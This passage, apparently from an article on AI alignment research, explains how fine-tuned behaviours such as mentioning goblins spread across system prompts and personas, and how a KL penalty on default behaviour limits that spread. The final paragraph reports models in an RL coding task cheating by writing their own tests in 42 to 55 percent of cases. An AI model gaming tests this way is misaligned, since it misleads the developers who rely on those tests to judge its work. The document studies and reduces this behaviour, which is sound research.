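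Developers sometimes want a rewarded behaviour to spread to situations that the training didn't cover. In a 2026 study, OpenAI rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios and found broad improvements on alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, including improvement in areas outside the training. The effects were much weaker in two other models, perhaps because the training data was less useful to them or they had less room to improve. How far a behaviour spreads may depend on the model as well as the reward.

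In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, the most direct follow-up to the goblins, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on responses that all mentioned goblins, with the same system prompt in every example. They then tested the models with other prompts. The percentages show the share of responses that mentioned goblins.

| Prompt used in training | With that prompt | With other prompts |
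|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant" (Qwen3-4B) | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| A persona | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then a persona | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The habit spread widely from the generic prompt but hardly at all from the personas. One of the personas was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and mentions of goblins were also mostly confined to that prompt.

In the last row, the models had first learned to mention goblins without a system prompt. That stage alone brought the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts to 46.4%, and training with a persona then raised it by another 22 points. This might help explain what happened at OpenAI. If reused responses had already made goblins part of the model's default behaviour, rewarding goblin mentions under the Nerdy prompt could have made them more common under every prompt.

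Zhao and colleagues propose that models have a default persona that influences all the others, and that a trained behaviour spreads more widely when the training prompt is closer to that default. They measured closeness by comparing the model's average internal activity under each prompt with its activity under the default. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four behaviours, prompts farther from the default tended to contain the trained behaviour better, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

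They also tested a way to limit the spread, by adding a penalty for changing what the model does without a system prompt:

loss = ordinary training loss + KL(starting model ‖ trained model), with no system prompt

When Qwen3-4B was trained to mention goblins under the generic prompt, this penalty cut the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%. The rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0%.

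These experiments used example responses rather than rewards. Zhao and colleagues tested a similar penalty with reinforcement learning, on a coding task in which the model could cheat by writing its own test. Cheating fell from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2%, and most of the gain in accuracy remained. But cheating also disappeared under the training prompt. That is a good result when the behaviour is unwanted everywhere, but a developer who wants to keep a playful style in one personality would need to check that the penalty doesn't remove it there too.
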